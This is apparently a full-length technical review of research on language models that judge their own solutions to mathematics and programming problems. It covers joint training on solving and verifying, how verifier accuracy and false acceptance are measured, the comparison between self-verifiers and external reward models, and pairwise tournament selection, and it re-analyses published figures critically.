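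The difference in length also has two possible explanations. Chen and colleagues think that a model with better judgment does less pointless rechecking. But the gap could also arise because practice at solving hard problems often makes solutions longer, while the judging-only run never rewards solutions and so doesn't directly push them to become longer. Their main comparison doesn't list lengths for the starting models, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from one model's solutions getting shorter and how much from the other's getting longer.

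### Training on both

Chen and colleagues then tried two ways of combining the tasks. Verify-Init trains the model on judging for 400 steps and then on solving for 600. Verify-Alter runs a phase of judging after every few steps of solving. They compared both with their own rerun of Zhang and colleagues' approach, which mixes the two tasks within each step.

| Model size | Solving only | Judging only | Mixed in each step | Verify-Init | Verify-Alter |
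|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |

Alternating between solving and judging beat solving-only training at every model size, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Training on judging first gave almost the same scores as training on judging alone, so the 600 steps of solving practice that followed added very little. Mixing the two tasks lowered accuracy at 7B by 1.7 points.

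In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues got better results from mixing the two tasks, as did the other groups that trained on both together. Each row below compares a joint method with solving-only training of the same model, using the average score on that group's mathematics tests. The tests differ between groups, so only the last column can be compared across rows, and only roughly.

| Method | Starting model | Solving only | Joint | Change |
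|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 52.9 | 56.6 | +3.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.0 | 43.8 | +0.7 |
| RISE | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 | +0.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 33.5 | +1.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | +1.2 |
| GRPO-Verif | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.4 | 38.5 | +0.1 |
| LaSeR | OctoThinker-3B | 30.8 | 32.8 | +2.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 42.7 | +0.9 |
| | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0 | 45.5 | +0.5 |

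Every change is positive, but most are about a point or less. Zhang and colleagues report their largest single gain on the 2024 AIME, where joint training raised the 1.5B model's score from 37.7 to 43.0 percent. With ten attempts at each of 30 problems, that is 129 correct attempts instead of 113. Random variation in the sampled answers alone gives this difference a standard error of up to 4 points, and variation between training runs would add to it. On AMC23, their 7B model did slightly worse with joint training (63.75 against 65.5). These tables give one score per training setup and don't show the spread across repeated runs. Consistent small gains across several research groups are more convincing than any one of these numbers, though groups are also more likely to publish a method that helped.

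Part of LaSeR's gain comes from adding the model's own scores to the reward for solving, not from learning to judge. When Yang and colleagues left those scores out of the reward, Qwen2.5-7B reached 41.1, compared with 41.8 when trained only to solve. The other two models kept most of their gains.

FABSVer, from 2026, has higher solving scores than RISE at all three model sizes (26.6, 33.9 and 44.1). But Pan and colleagues copied the solving-only scores from Liu and colleagues instead of running that baseline. Their own runs used a different algorithm and kept updating the reference model. They also first fine-tuned the two smaller models on correct solutions from the 7B model's training run. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much the checking contributed.

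### Does practice at solving improve checking?

Chen and colleagues found that training a model to solve problems doesn't make it better at checking answers. But Wang and colleagues report that solving-only training raised Qwen2.5-3B's checking accuracy from 16.2 to 32.9 percent, and that GRPO-Verif raised it further, to 37.1 percent.

Accounting for the share of correct solutions removes most of the disagreement. After solving-only training, Wang and colleagues' model solved 38.4 percent of problems, so a judge that approved every solution would have been right 38.4 percent of the time, and one that rejected every solution 61.6 percent. A judge that ignored the solutions would score between the two. The model's actual score of 32.9 percent is below both, and so is the 37.1 percent that GRPO-Verif reached with a solve rate of 38.5 percent.

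Scores that low suggest that many responses contained no usable verdict. The prompt asks for PASS or FAIL in a box, and a base model that hasn't learned to follow such instructions will often fail to do this. The doubling is therefore probably due to more readable verdicts and more correct solutions to approve. It is not good evidence that the model got better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

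Liu and colleagues' results follow a similar pattern:

| Qwen2.5 size | Untrained: solving | Untrained: checking | Solving-only training: solving | Solving-only training: checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.1 | 20.2 | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| 3B | 14.1 | 25.3 | 32.5 | 35.8 |
| 7B | 17.5 | 50.5 | 41.7 | 46.6 |

After training on solving, each model's checking accuracy was 3 to 5 points above its solve rate, as would happen if it approved nearly every solution. The untrained 7B model must have rejected many of its wrong solutions, since it judged about half of its solutions correctly while solving only 17.5 percent of problems. Training on solving apparently made it more lenient. Checking accuracy rose in the smaller models and fell in the largest one, although all three seem to have ended up approving nearly everything.

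The scoring format also affects measured checking accuracy. RISE uses different scores for a wrong boxed answer and a missing box, and a judge that correctly calls a solution wrong gets no credit if it confuses the two. The format can also give a strict judge high accuracy on very hard tests, where most solutions are wrong. RISE raised the 1.5B model's checking accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 5 to 85 percent, but the model solved only 2.9 percent of those problems, so always predicting the score for a wrong boxed answer could have reached about 97 percent.

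Yang and colleagues used a fairer measure, the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and one that flips a fair coin scores 50. Training only on solving raised OctoThinker-3B's score from 15.7 to 51.0 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 32.9 to 49.2. It lowered the score of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which had already had reinforcement learning on solving, from 43.3 to 38.8. Even the two increases are weak evidence of better judgment, because a score around 50 can come from either a lenient judge with some skill or random guessing.

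A model judging its own work also faces a different test as it improves, because the number and kind of its mistakes change. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by having every model judge the same solutions, written by a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model size | Untrained | After training on solving | After training on judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
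| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training on solving problems had no effect on how well the smallest model judged solutions, and it made the middle one worse. At 7B, it helped almost as much as training on judging. The asymmetry that Chen and colleagues describe is therefore clear in their smaller models but not in their largest, at least when the models judge solutions they didn't write.

Work on other models also suggests that solving practice can damage judgment. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models trained to solve visual problems. All four were worse than their common starting model at choosing the better of two answers, a task in which a model can't approve both. Training on such choices improved both judging and solving.

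*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes experiments with differently trained versions of Qwen3-4B on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. Each version judged its own attempts, either from the final answer alone or from the full reasoning. Versions that were better at solving were also better at judging from the final answer (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging from the full reasoning (−0.53).

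Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 56 percent of the 2024 AIME problems and scored 91.8 as a judge of its full reasoning. After training on all five domains at once, it solved 81.2 percent, but its judging score fell to 86.2, only 5 points above what it would have earned by approving every answer. Training on tool use alone instead raised the average judging score across four domains from 83.3 to 91.1. The researchers suggest that a model using tools has to keep checking what each call returns, and so practices judging.

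### Checks that change nothing

Models often write "let's verify" in the middle of a solution without checking anything that matters, which Liu and colleagues call superficial self-reflection. In one of their examples, the task is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. A model trained only to solve problems answers 222. It then "verifies" that 222 is even and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3, but never checks divisibility by 5. The RISE model answers 2220 and checks both the final zero and the sum of the digits.

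One example could be luck, so Liu and colleagues also counted solutions containing words such as "verify" or "recheck". RISE increased the share of such solutions by about one percentage point at 3B and 7B, and hardly at all at 1.5B. Among these solutions, the RISE models' accuracy was 1.7 to 6.5 points higher than that of models trained only to solve. But the RISE and solving-only models may have used these words on different problems, which could explain some of the difference.

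Chen and colleagues tested this more directly. They took solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 cut them off partway and insert mistakes. Each model then had to continue from the damaged reasoning. The model trained on judging recovered far more often than the starting model, while the one trained on solving did only slightly better. This is the best evidence that practice at judging carries over into the reasoning itself. However, like Silver and colleagues' experiments, the test used planted mistakes instead of the model's own.

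Empty checking also occurs in much more capable systems. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The researchers rebuilt the state of the computer at the point where each agent first had a complete solution, then ran the official tests on that solution. The agents went on to check their work in 99.5 percent of cases, but they caught only 61 percent of the wrong solutions and repaired only about half of the ones they caught. When a check found no problem, the solution was correct only 52 percent of the time.

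### Why judging might help

One explanation is that judging a solution often involves solving the problem. If a model has to judge the answer of 42 to Tim's cable problem, the surest way to earn the reward is to recalculate the price of the bundle, get 16 dollars and see that the savings should be 34. The reward for saying "No" then reinforces the correct calculation, even though the model was only asked for a verdict. This would explain how a model can learn to solve problems without any reward for solving them.

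It also fits a result from programming, where the model can judge a solution without writing its own. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to write programs and to judge programs written by another model. With a fifth of its training data used for judging, the 4B model scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 56.6 when trained only on solving. Training only on judging did worse than training only on solving, because the model became less able to write complete programs. The 2.4-point gain may overstate the benefit, since the researchers also used LiveCodeBench to choose which version of the model to keep.

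Judging may also help simply by giving the model more to learn from. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct, they give GRPO no training signal for solving, but the model's verdicts on them may still differ and provide a signal for judging. If this were the main reason, more judging should lead to better solving. Liu and colleagues varied the number of solutions the model judged per batch, from zero to the number of problems in the batch. As that number increased, checking kept improving, while solving improved, dipped slightly and then improved again.

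A third possibility is that the second task acts as regularization and keeps the model from adapting too narrowly to the first. Such narrowing does happen, since training only on solving makes the model worse at judging answers. But if variety were all that mattered, mixing the tasks within each step should have worked about as well as alternating between them, and Chen and colleagues found that it worked less well.

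These experiments can't separate the three explanations, because no experiment replaced judging with a different second task or trained the judge on shuffled labels. If shuffled labels improved solving as much as correct labels, learning to judge correctly could not be the cause. The question is also open for larger models. Chen and colleagues list model size and the focus on mathematics among their limitations, and all but one of the models in the joint-training comparisons above are Qwen models or derived from them.

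The closest evidence from larger models comes from Luo and colleagues, who trained Qwen3.5 models with 9 to 35 billion parameters on terminal tasks. The model being trained first produced a solution, then a stronger model checked and repaired it. Training only on the stronger model's checks and repairs raised the success rate by 10 to 17 percentage points. It also beat imitation of the stronger model's complete work by 4 to 9 points, so practice at checking and repairing one's own attempts seems especially valuable. However, the models learned by imitation instead of reinforcement. They also learned to repair as well as to judge, so the gain can't be credited to better judgment alone.

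## How does a model's own verifier compare with an external one?

A jointly trained model can choose among its own attempts at test time, which would otherwise require a separate verifier. The main kinds of verifier have different requirements and fail in different ways.

| | Rule-based checker | Separately trained verifier | Self-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed at test time | An answer key or a test program | A second model | Nothing but the solver |
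| Fit to the solver's current outputs | Good, if the program can read the answer | Depends on the verifier's training data | Good, if training uses recent solutions |
| Cost of a verdict | Almost nothing | Memory for a second model, plus a score or critique | A critique, or a single token |
| Independence of errors | High | Varies with how similar the two models are | Low |
| Can training the solver change it? | No | No, though a solver can learn to exploit it | Yes, at every update |

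A rule-based checker is the most reliable, but it usually needs an answer key, and few problems that still need solving come with one. Programming and formal mathematics are exceptions, because compilers, unit tests and proof checkers can work without a known answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these tools alongside exact answer checkers.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 open models as solvers and verifiers on nine sets of problems. Verification helped most when the verifier came from a different model family and least when a model checked itself, partly because models tend to miss mistakes like their own. None of these models had joint training, so the result is a baseline that such training has to improve on.

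Sharing parameters between solver and verifier can also make a model worse at solving problems. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems by reinforcement learning and, in the same updates, to predict "Yes" or "No" on whether each solution was correct. With GRPO, putting more weight on these verdicts raised their accuracy from about 50 to 80 percent on a balanced set, but cut the share of problems solved from about 54 to 35 percent. With leave-one-out PPO, a moderate weight gave the best problem-solving results and also accurate verdicts.

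### The mismatch argument

Zhang and colleagues argue that a general reward model scores a specially trained solver's outputs inaccurately. Reinforcement learning narrows the solver's writing to a particular style, while the reward model was trained on more ordinary solutions. A self-verifier avoids this problem because it is trained on the solver's recent outputs.

They tested the argument by giving each method 16 attempts per problem. Majority voting returns the most common answer. Best-of-N returns the attempt with the highest score, here from an external 8-billion-parameter reward model. Self-verification uses the weighted vote described earlier, in which the model's own scores add to the votes.

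| Solver | Method | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Self-verification | 87.2 | 26.7 | 19.0 | 73.3 | 39.7 |
| | Majority voting | 86.0 | 23.7 | 21.7 | 71.3 | 39.1 |
| | Best-of-N | 85.0 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 64.3 | 37.9 |
| 1.5B | Self-verification | 93.6 | 57.7 | 37.7 | 92.0 | 51.0 |
| | Majority voting | 91.0 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 87.5 | 47.6 |
| | Best-of-N | 86.0 | 46.3 | 33.7 | 83.8 | 43.4 |

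The external reward model did worse than majority voting on every test, as did two other methods that used it to guide solutions step by step. These results fit the mismatch argument, but the reward model was also poor, which would produce the same results on its own.

It is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) list its results on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. It scored 26.6, compared with 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a reward model of similar size. On flawed solutions to problems from the MATH collection, it found the first error only 21 percent of the time.

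It also does badly with a solver that hasn't had this kind of unusual training. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to guide a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by choosing among eight candidates at each step. The average score over six mathematics tests was 43.0, compared with 48.0 for a majority vote among eight attempts. The better Qwen reward model reached 46.8, still below the vote. In *SCAN* (2025), the two reward models did slightly better than voting with best-of-8, scoring 69.0 and 70.1 against 68.7. So a reward model can struggle to beat a vote even without a mismatch.

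Zhang and colleagues offer more direct evidence by measuring how closely the reward model's scores track correctness on MATH500. The correlation was 0.449 for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.423 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 0.375 for their own 7B model. But this kind of correlation also falls when wrong solutions become rare. If the average scores of right and wrong solutions differ by $d$ standard deviations, and a share $p$ of the solutions is right, the correlation is

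$$r = \frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1 + d^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

If the reward model reaches a correlation of 0.449 on a solver that is right half the time, the same $d$ gives only 0.35 on a solver that is right 83.6 percent of the time, as the jointly trained 7B model is. The measured correlation is higher, at 0.375. The comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist, is fairer, but with 500 solutions each, a difference of 0.05 is within sampling error.

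Feng and colleagues ran a stronger test, using a good reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, to choose among solutions by two strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The reward model did no better than majority voting. Letting each model score its own solutions helped a little. With 32 attempts, QwQ-32B rose from 86.7 to 90.0 percent on AIME24, or one more problem out of 30. This fits the mismatch argument, but QwQ-32B is also the better judge on ProcessBench, scoring 83.7 against the reward model's 78.3, so its advantage may come more from ability than from familiarity. It was also lenient, and on one hard problem it accepted 55 of its 64 solutions when only three of the 64 were right.

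If familiarity does matter, it doesn't seem to require shared parameters. Sareen and colleagues trained a separate verifier on solutions saved from the same reinforcement-learning run, and it was about as accurate as the joint one. The joint verifier also worked on a solver it hadn't trained with, the original base model, which solved only 34 percent of problems in one attempt, compared with 59 percent for the trained model. Weighting the base model's answers by the verifier's scores beat a majority vote by about 5 percentage points. Training on suitable solutions therefore seems to be enough, and an external verifier can be trained on them too.

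### What the weighted vote can change

Suppose that eight of 16 attempts at Tim's cable problem give 42, seven give 34 and one gives another answer. Majority voting returns 42. Best-of-N returns 42 if any of those eight solutions gets the top score, so a single overrated mistake can decide the result. A weighted vote counts all 16 scores, so it can return 34 if the verifier scores the seven solutions that give 34 much higher and the weight $\alpha$ is large enough.

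With 16 attempts and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, however, the scores can only break ties. An answer that trails the leader has at most seven votes, so perfect scores add at most 0.7 to its total, which is not enough to close a gap of at least one vote.

Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 for the 1.5B model, which shows the larger gains in the table. Its gain over majority voting means that either ties were common or something else differed between the two methods, such as the sampled solutions. Their test of different weights points to the second explanation. The 1.5B model scored 92.6 on MATH500 with $\alpha$ at 0.03 and 93.6 with $\alpha$ at 0.1. At both settings the scores only break ties, and they break them the same way, so the same solutions and scores would lead to the same answers. The one-point difference must have another source, which could also account for part of the 2.6-point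 gain over majority voting. With $\alpha$ at 1, where the scores can do more than break ties, the model scored 91.0, the same as majority voting.

The 7B model used an $\alpha$ of 1, so its results are a better test of self-verification. On MATH500 it beat majority voting by 1.2 points, or six problems out of 500. It got nine more correct answers out of 300 than majority voting on AIME24 and eight fewer on AIME25, a net gain of one correct answer out of 600.

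The comparison also favours self-verification in two ways. First, it never used the external reward model's scores to weight votes, although they might have been more useful there. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes two versions of a reward model that did worse than majority voting when used alone but did better when their scores weighted the votes. Second, the comparison didn't give majority voting extra attempts to match the additional text generated for the critiques. By Zhang and colleagues' token counts, 16 critiques use about as much text as four more solutions from the 7B model, or nearly six from the 1.5B model.

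They report that self-verification takes less time than best-of-N, but they ran the solver on fast serving software and the reward model on a slower general-purpose library, because the reward model was hard to adapt to the faster system. A reward model only has to read a solution, while a self-verifier of this kind has to write a critique, so self-verification might be slower if both ran on equally fast software. It would still save memory, because it runs one model instead of two.

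### What an accuracy of 87 percent hides

Zhang and colleagues also found that their 7B model judged its own MATH500 solutions with 87.2 percent accuracy, compared with 85.2 percent for GPT-4o. But the model solves 83.6 percent of these problems, so a judge that always said "Yes" would be about 83.6 percent accurate.

The paper also gives an F1 score, from which we can work out how many wrong solutions the model caught. F1 combines the share of accepted solutions that are right (precision) with the share of right solutions that the judge accepts (recall). If $A$ is the number of right solutions accepted and $E$ is the number of wrong verdicts of either kind,

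$$F_1 = \frac{2A}{2A + E}$$

An accuracy of 87.2 percent on 500 solutions means 436 correct verdicts and 64 wrong ones. Given an F1 of 92.83 percent, 414 of the correct verdicts are acceptances and only 22 are rejections.

The paper doesn't define its F1, but other common versions don't fit its reported results. If F1 measured how well the model detects wrong solutions, there would have to be at least 414 wrong solutions. If it were the plain average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions, it couldn't exceed the accuracy.

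The last step needs the number of right solutions in the batch. Zhang and colleagues say that their 7B model wrote the solutions, but not whether these are the same ones that produced the 83.6 percent figure. If they are, 418 were right and 82 were wrong. They appear to be the same, because the accuracy and F1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most accurate outside model tested, imply that it accepted exactly 418 right solutions.

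| Judge | Accuracy | Right solutions accepted, of 418 | Wrong solutions rejected, of 82 | Share of accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to everything | 83.6 | 418 | 0 | 83.6 |
| The 7B model itself | 87.2 | 414 | 22 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.0 | 296 | 39 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 402 | 24 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.0 | 411 | 34 | 89.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.2 | 418 | 33 | 89.5 |

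The self-verifier caught 22 of 82 wrong solutions, or 27 percent, so its false acceptance rate was 73 percent, compared with 60 percent for Claude. Some of the solutions it accepted may have been right, since the rule-based checker can mark a right answer wrong because of its format. But that would affect every judge in the table, and three of the four outside models clearly caught more errors than the self-verifier.

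On AIME24, the 1.5B model judged solutions with 56.67 percent accuracy and an F1 of 67.72. With ten solutions to each of 30 problems, it gave 170 correct verdicts, accepting about 136 correct solutions and rejecting about 34 incorrect ones. No whole-number split gives exactly that F1, perhaps because a few responses had no readable verdict. Claude's figures do match a whole-number split exactly, with 132 correct solutions accepted and 61 incorrect ones rejected.

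Both verifiers accepted more than 129 solutions, the number that would be right at the model's reported solve rate of 43 percent, so this must be a different batch. If it had 136 right solutions and 164 wrong ones, the self-verifier rejected 21 percent of the wrong ones and Claude rejected 37 percent. Rejecting every solution would then have scored 54.7 percent, only two points below the self-verifier. If 150 solutions were right, the self-verifier rejected 23 percent of the wrong ones and Claude rejected 41 percent.

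The jointly trained model did better than the starting model, which accepted only 91 right solutions and rejected 23 wrong ones in the same test. But most of the improvement came from accepting more right solutions rather than rejecting more wrong ones.

### What a dedicated verifier can do

Heimdall, the separately trained verifier from Shi and Jin, did much better on problems of the same kind. It learned from solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. During training, its accuracy on AIME24 solutions rose from 62.5 to 94.5 percent. Shi and Jin also used AIME24 to choose which version to keep, so AIME25 is the better test. There, a vote over 64 verdicts on each solution was right about 96 percent of the time. Approving every solution would have scored only 54.2 percent, the solver's own accuracy. Even if all of Heimdall's mistakes were false acceptances, it would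 have accepted about 9 percent of the wrong solutions.

Heimdall also improved the choice of answers. It scores each answer by its average verdict, minus a penalty that is larger when fewer attempts reached that answer. With 256 attempts at each AIME25 problem and 64 verdicts on each attempt, it solved 83.3 percent of the problems, while majority voting levelled off at 70 percent. In one case it picked the only right solution among 256, which a majority vote could hardly have done. However, reaching 83.3 percent took more than 16,000 verdicts per problem.

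The verifier also worked on solvers it had not trained on. It was about 90 percent accurate in judging AIME25 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemini solves most of these problems and a verifier could score well by accepting every solution. Still, the result is evidence that an external verifier can judge a solver it hasn't seen.

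Not all of this can be credited to keeping the verifier separate, because Heimdall also reasons at length and judges each solution many times, whereas the self-verifiers of Zhang and colleagues are small and write one critique. No experiment here compares the two designs with equal model size, training data and compute. Sareen and colleagues came closest and found little difference.

Shi and Jin trained Heimdall with a plain reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, but left out problems that the solver always or never got right. Accuracy was lower when they kept those problems in. This supports the suggestion that the dynamic reward helped mainly by removing such problems, though the model and algorithm were different.

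### How to measure a verifier

A useful report on a verifier gives both the false acceptance rate and the share of right solutions rejected, because a verifier can bring either one to zero by rejecting everything or accepting everything. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong MATH500 solutions and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. Most model-based verifiers also lean towards accepting, but one reward model accepted only 2 percent of artificially corrupted solutions and rejected 39 percent of right ones.

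These rates also depend on how much agreement the verifier requires. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system in which two versions of Nvidia's Nemotron model write olympiad proofs and judge them, with each version judging every proof eight times. The false acceptance rate was about 1 percent when all 16 judgments had to be approvals, and 17 percent when 14 were enough. So a model family can judge its own work strictly, but requiring all 16 approvals also rejected some correct proofs.

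Lu and colleagues propose a measure called verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the solver's accuracy. It estimates how much the solver would improve if it kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. On the MATH500 figures above, the 7B self-verifier's gain is 3.7 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 20 points less accurate as a verifier but has the same gain, because it rejects more of both the right and the wrong solutions. The solver would therefore need more attempts before Llama accepted an answer.

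Verifier gain tracked real improvements well in their experiments, especially when the solver could make up to ten attempts. It can overestimate the improvement, though, because a rejected attempt often belongs to a hard problem, where the next attempt will probably fail too. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is also misleading unless it is reported with the solver's accuracy. *RIDE* (2025) reports a share of around 90 percent for both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 as judges, but we can't tell from that figure how many of the wrong solutions they accepted unless we know how many there were.

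Choosing well among attempts depends on scoring right solutions higher than wrong ones. A verifier that gives every right solution 0.95 and every wrong one 0.90 accepts everything at a threshold of 0.5, but best-of-N would still pick a right solution whenever there was one. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses it to compare verifiers, and Shi and Jin report it for Heimdall.

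But when AUROC compares solutions to different problems, a verifier can do well just by recognizing which problems are easy. To measure whether it can choose between answers to the same problem, such as 34 and 42, the test has to compare solutions to that problem. *ProofVerifier* (2026), a more recent paper that trained a separate verifier, did this with 18 competition problems and 48 human-graded proofs for each. It repeatedly drew a few proofs of the same problem, had the verifier pick the best one, and averaged the human grades of the proofs picked. The 8-billion-parameter version of the verifier chose better proofs than the model it started from and was competitive with closed commercial models.

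## Does comparing two answers work better than grading each alone?

Most of the self-verifiers described so far grade each solution on its own, which helps little when nearly every solution gets the top score. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write 16 programs for a task about matching numbers to the groups they divide, then rate each program from 1 to 10. Only four programs were correct. Three of those got a 10, but so did nine wrong ones, so a random choice among the top-rated programs would be right one time in four, the same as a random choice among all 16.

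Singh and colleagues call this score saturation. To avoid it, they show the model two of its own solutions side by side. V1 includes a method for ranking solutions through these comparisons and a method for training one model to both solve problems and compare solutions.

### How the tournament works

Comparing every pair of 16 solutions would take 120 comparisons. V1 uses 16, 32 or 48, with a scheme based on the Swiss system in chess, where players meet opponents with similar records. In each comparison, the model reads the problem and two solutions, reasons about them and gives each a rating $r$ from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and a bigger gap gives the result more weight:

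$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ 0.1\right)$$

A solution's score is its weighted share of wins, where $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

The tournament starts by comparing random pairs until every solution has met at least two opponents, so that a single unlucky match can't determine its rank. The remaining comparisons pair solutions with similar scores, because those matches provide the most information about the ranking.

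Suppose the model tries Tim's cable problem four times. Attempt A gives the right answer, 34. Attempts B and C give 42 because the model misreads "each", and D gives 30 because it leaves out the discount.

| Round | Match | Ratings | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, random pairs | A beats B | 9 to 3 | 0.67 |
| | C beats D | 6 to 5 | 0.11 |
| 2, second opponent | A beats C | 9 to 4 | 0.56 |
| | D beats B | 7 to 2 | 0.56 |
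| 3, near-equals | D beats A | 8 to 7 | 0.11 |
| | B ties with C | 3 to 3 | 0.1 |

After two rounds, A has a score of 1, D has 0.83, C has 0.17 and B has 0, so the third round pairs A with D. The model mistakenly rates D slightly higher. A and D now have two wins and one loss each, but A's wins were more decisive, so A finishes first with 0.92 to D's 0.86.

The weights can't correct every mistake in a close match, because a solution that wins all its matches scores 1 no matter how close they were. An undefeated wrong answer would therefore have finished ahead of A.

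The choice of pairs matters a lot. On 131 LiveCodeBench problems, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B solved 100 (76.3 percent) when the tournament chose the pairs and 95 (72.5 percent) with the same number of random pairs. Singh and colleagues also report that the tournament beat single grading by 4.6 percentage points on this test. If that figure comes from the same run, the model solved 94 problems with single grading, only one fewer than with random pairs.

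### Results against single grading

With 16 solutions per problem, the tournament raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on CodeContests, a set of 165 programming problems, from 66.1 to 73.3 percent, a gain of 12 problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 39.4 to 46.1 percent. The largest gain on the 2025 AIME was 10 points, or only three problems.

SWE-bench Lite is closer to ordinary programming work, with 300 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue and then judged them without running any code. Choosing by tournament resolved 33.3 percent of the issues, compared with 28.3 percent for single grading and 26.3 percent for always taking the first patch. Single grading may have done little better than the first patch because it often chose that patch. In the published examples, its rankings mostly follow the patches'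 numbering, as they would if many grades were tied.

Side-by-side comparison can also pick the wrong answer. For one issue, the tournament ranked an elaborate two-file patch that broke other code above a short patch that worked. On one LiveCodeBench problem, single grading gave all 16 programs a 10, and the tournament ranked the only correct one last. Single grading picked the correct program, but only because it came first in the list.

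In many of these results, the tournament used more judging calls than single grading. Singh and colleagues ran a fairer test that gave each method 64 calls in total. Single grading used them for 32 solutions and 32 grades, and the tournament used them for 16 solutions and 48 comparisons. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33 percent on the programming tests with single grading and 45 percent with the tournament. However, single grading could also have graded the same 16 solutions three times each and averaged the results, which would have broken many ties.

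In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score AI agents' attempts at command-line tasks. When the model scored each attempt once, 26.7 percent of pairs tied. Averaging 16 scores per attempt cut this to 5.5 percent. They eliminated ties by averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of taking only the most likely score.

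In one of their examples, ordinary scores favoured the right attempt in 12 of 100 trials and tied in the other 88. Breaking those ties at random would have given the right choice in about 56 trials overall. The probability-weighted scores were right in 69, or 77 with a finer scale. The judge's prompt contained both attempts, so seeing two solutions together doesn't by itself prevent saturation.

Other work on judges has produced mixed results. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score other models' chat responses out of 100. GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 3,662 pairs where reference scores favoured one. When asked to compare the two directly, it chose the favoured response 78.5 percent of the time, so it could often detect a difference that its scores did not show.

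But in a smaller test with four responses per prompt, comparing every pair worked worse than grading each response alone. With GPT-5 as judge, single grades achieved 79.8 percent of the possible improvement over a random choice, while comparisons achieved 68.6 percent and used twice as many tokens. With GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 26.2 percent for single grades and 12.3 percent for comparisons. The test used only 40 prompts for GPT-5 and 100 for GPT-4.1-mini, but it suggests that comparison isn't always better.

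What the judge is asked may matter just as much. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) split each comparison into separate votes on aspects such as logical soundness. On all five sets of tasks, both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini chose better solutions from among their own when they compared them this way than when they approved or rejected each one alone on the same aspects.

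Guan and Du also had smaller models judge larger models' work by asking them which of two solutions was better, five times per match. In nine of ten cases, this did worse than approving solutions one at a time on specific aspects. On GPT-5.2's solutions to AIME problems, the general question led to 69.3 percent accuracy, single approvals to 78.0 percent, and comparisons by aspect to 82.7 percent.

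### Training a model to compare its own solutions

V1's training method adds a term for comparisons to the usual objective for solving:

$$J = J_{\text{solve}} + \lambda J_{\text{pair}}$$

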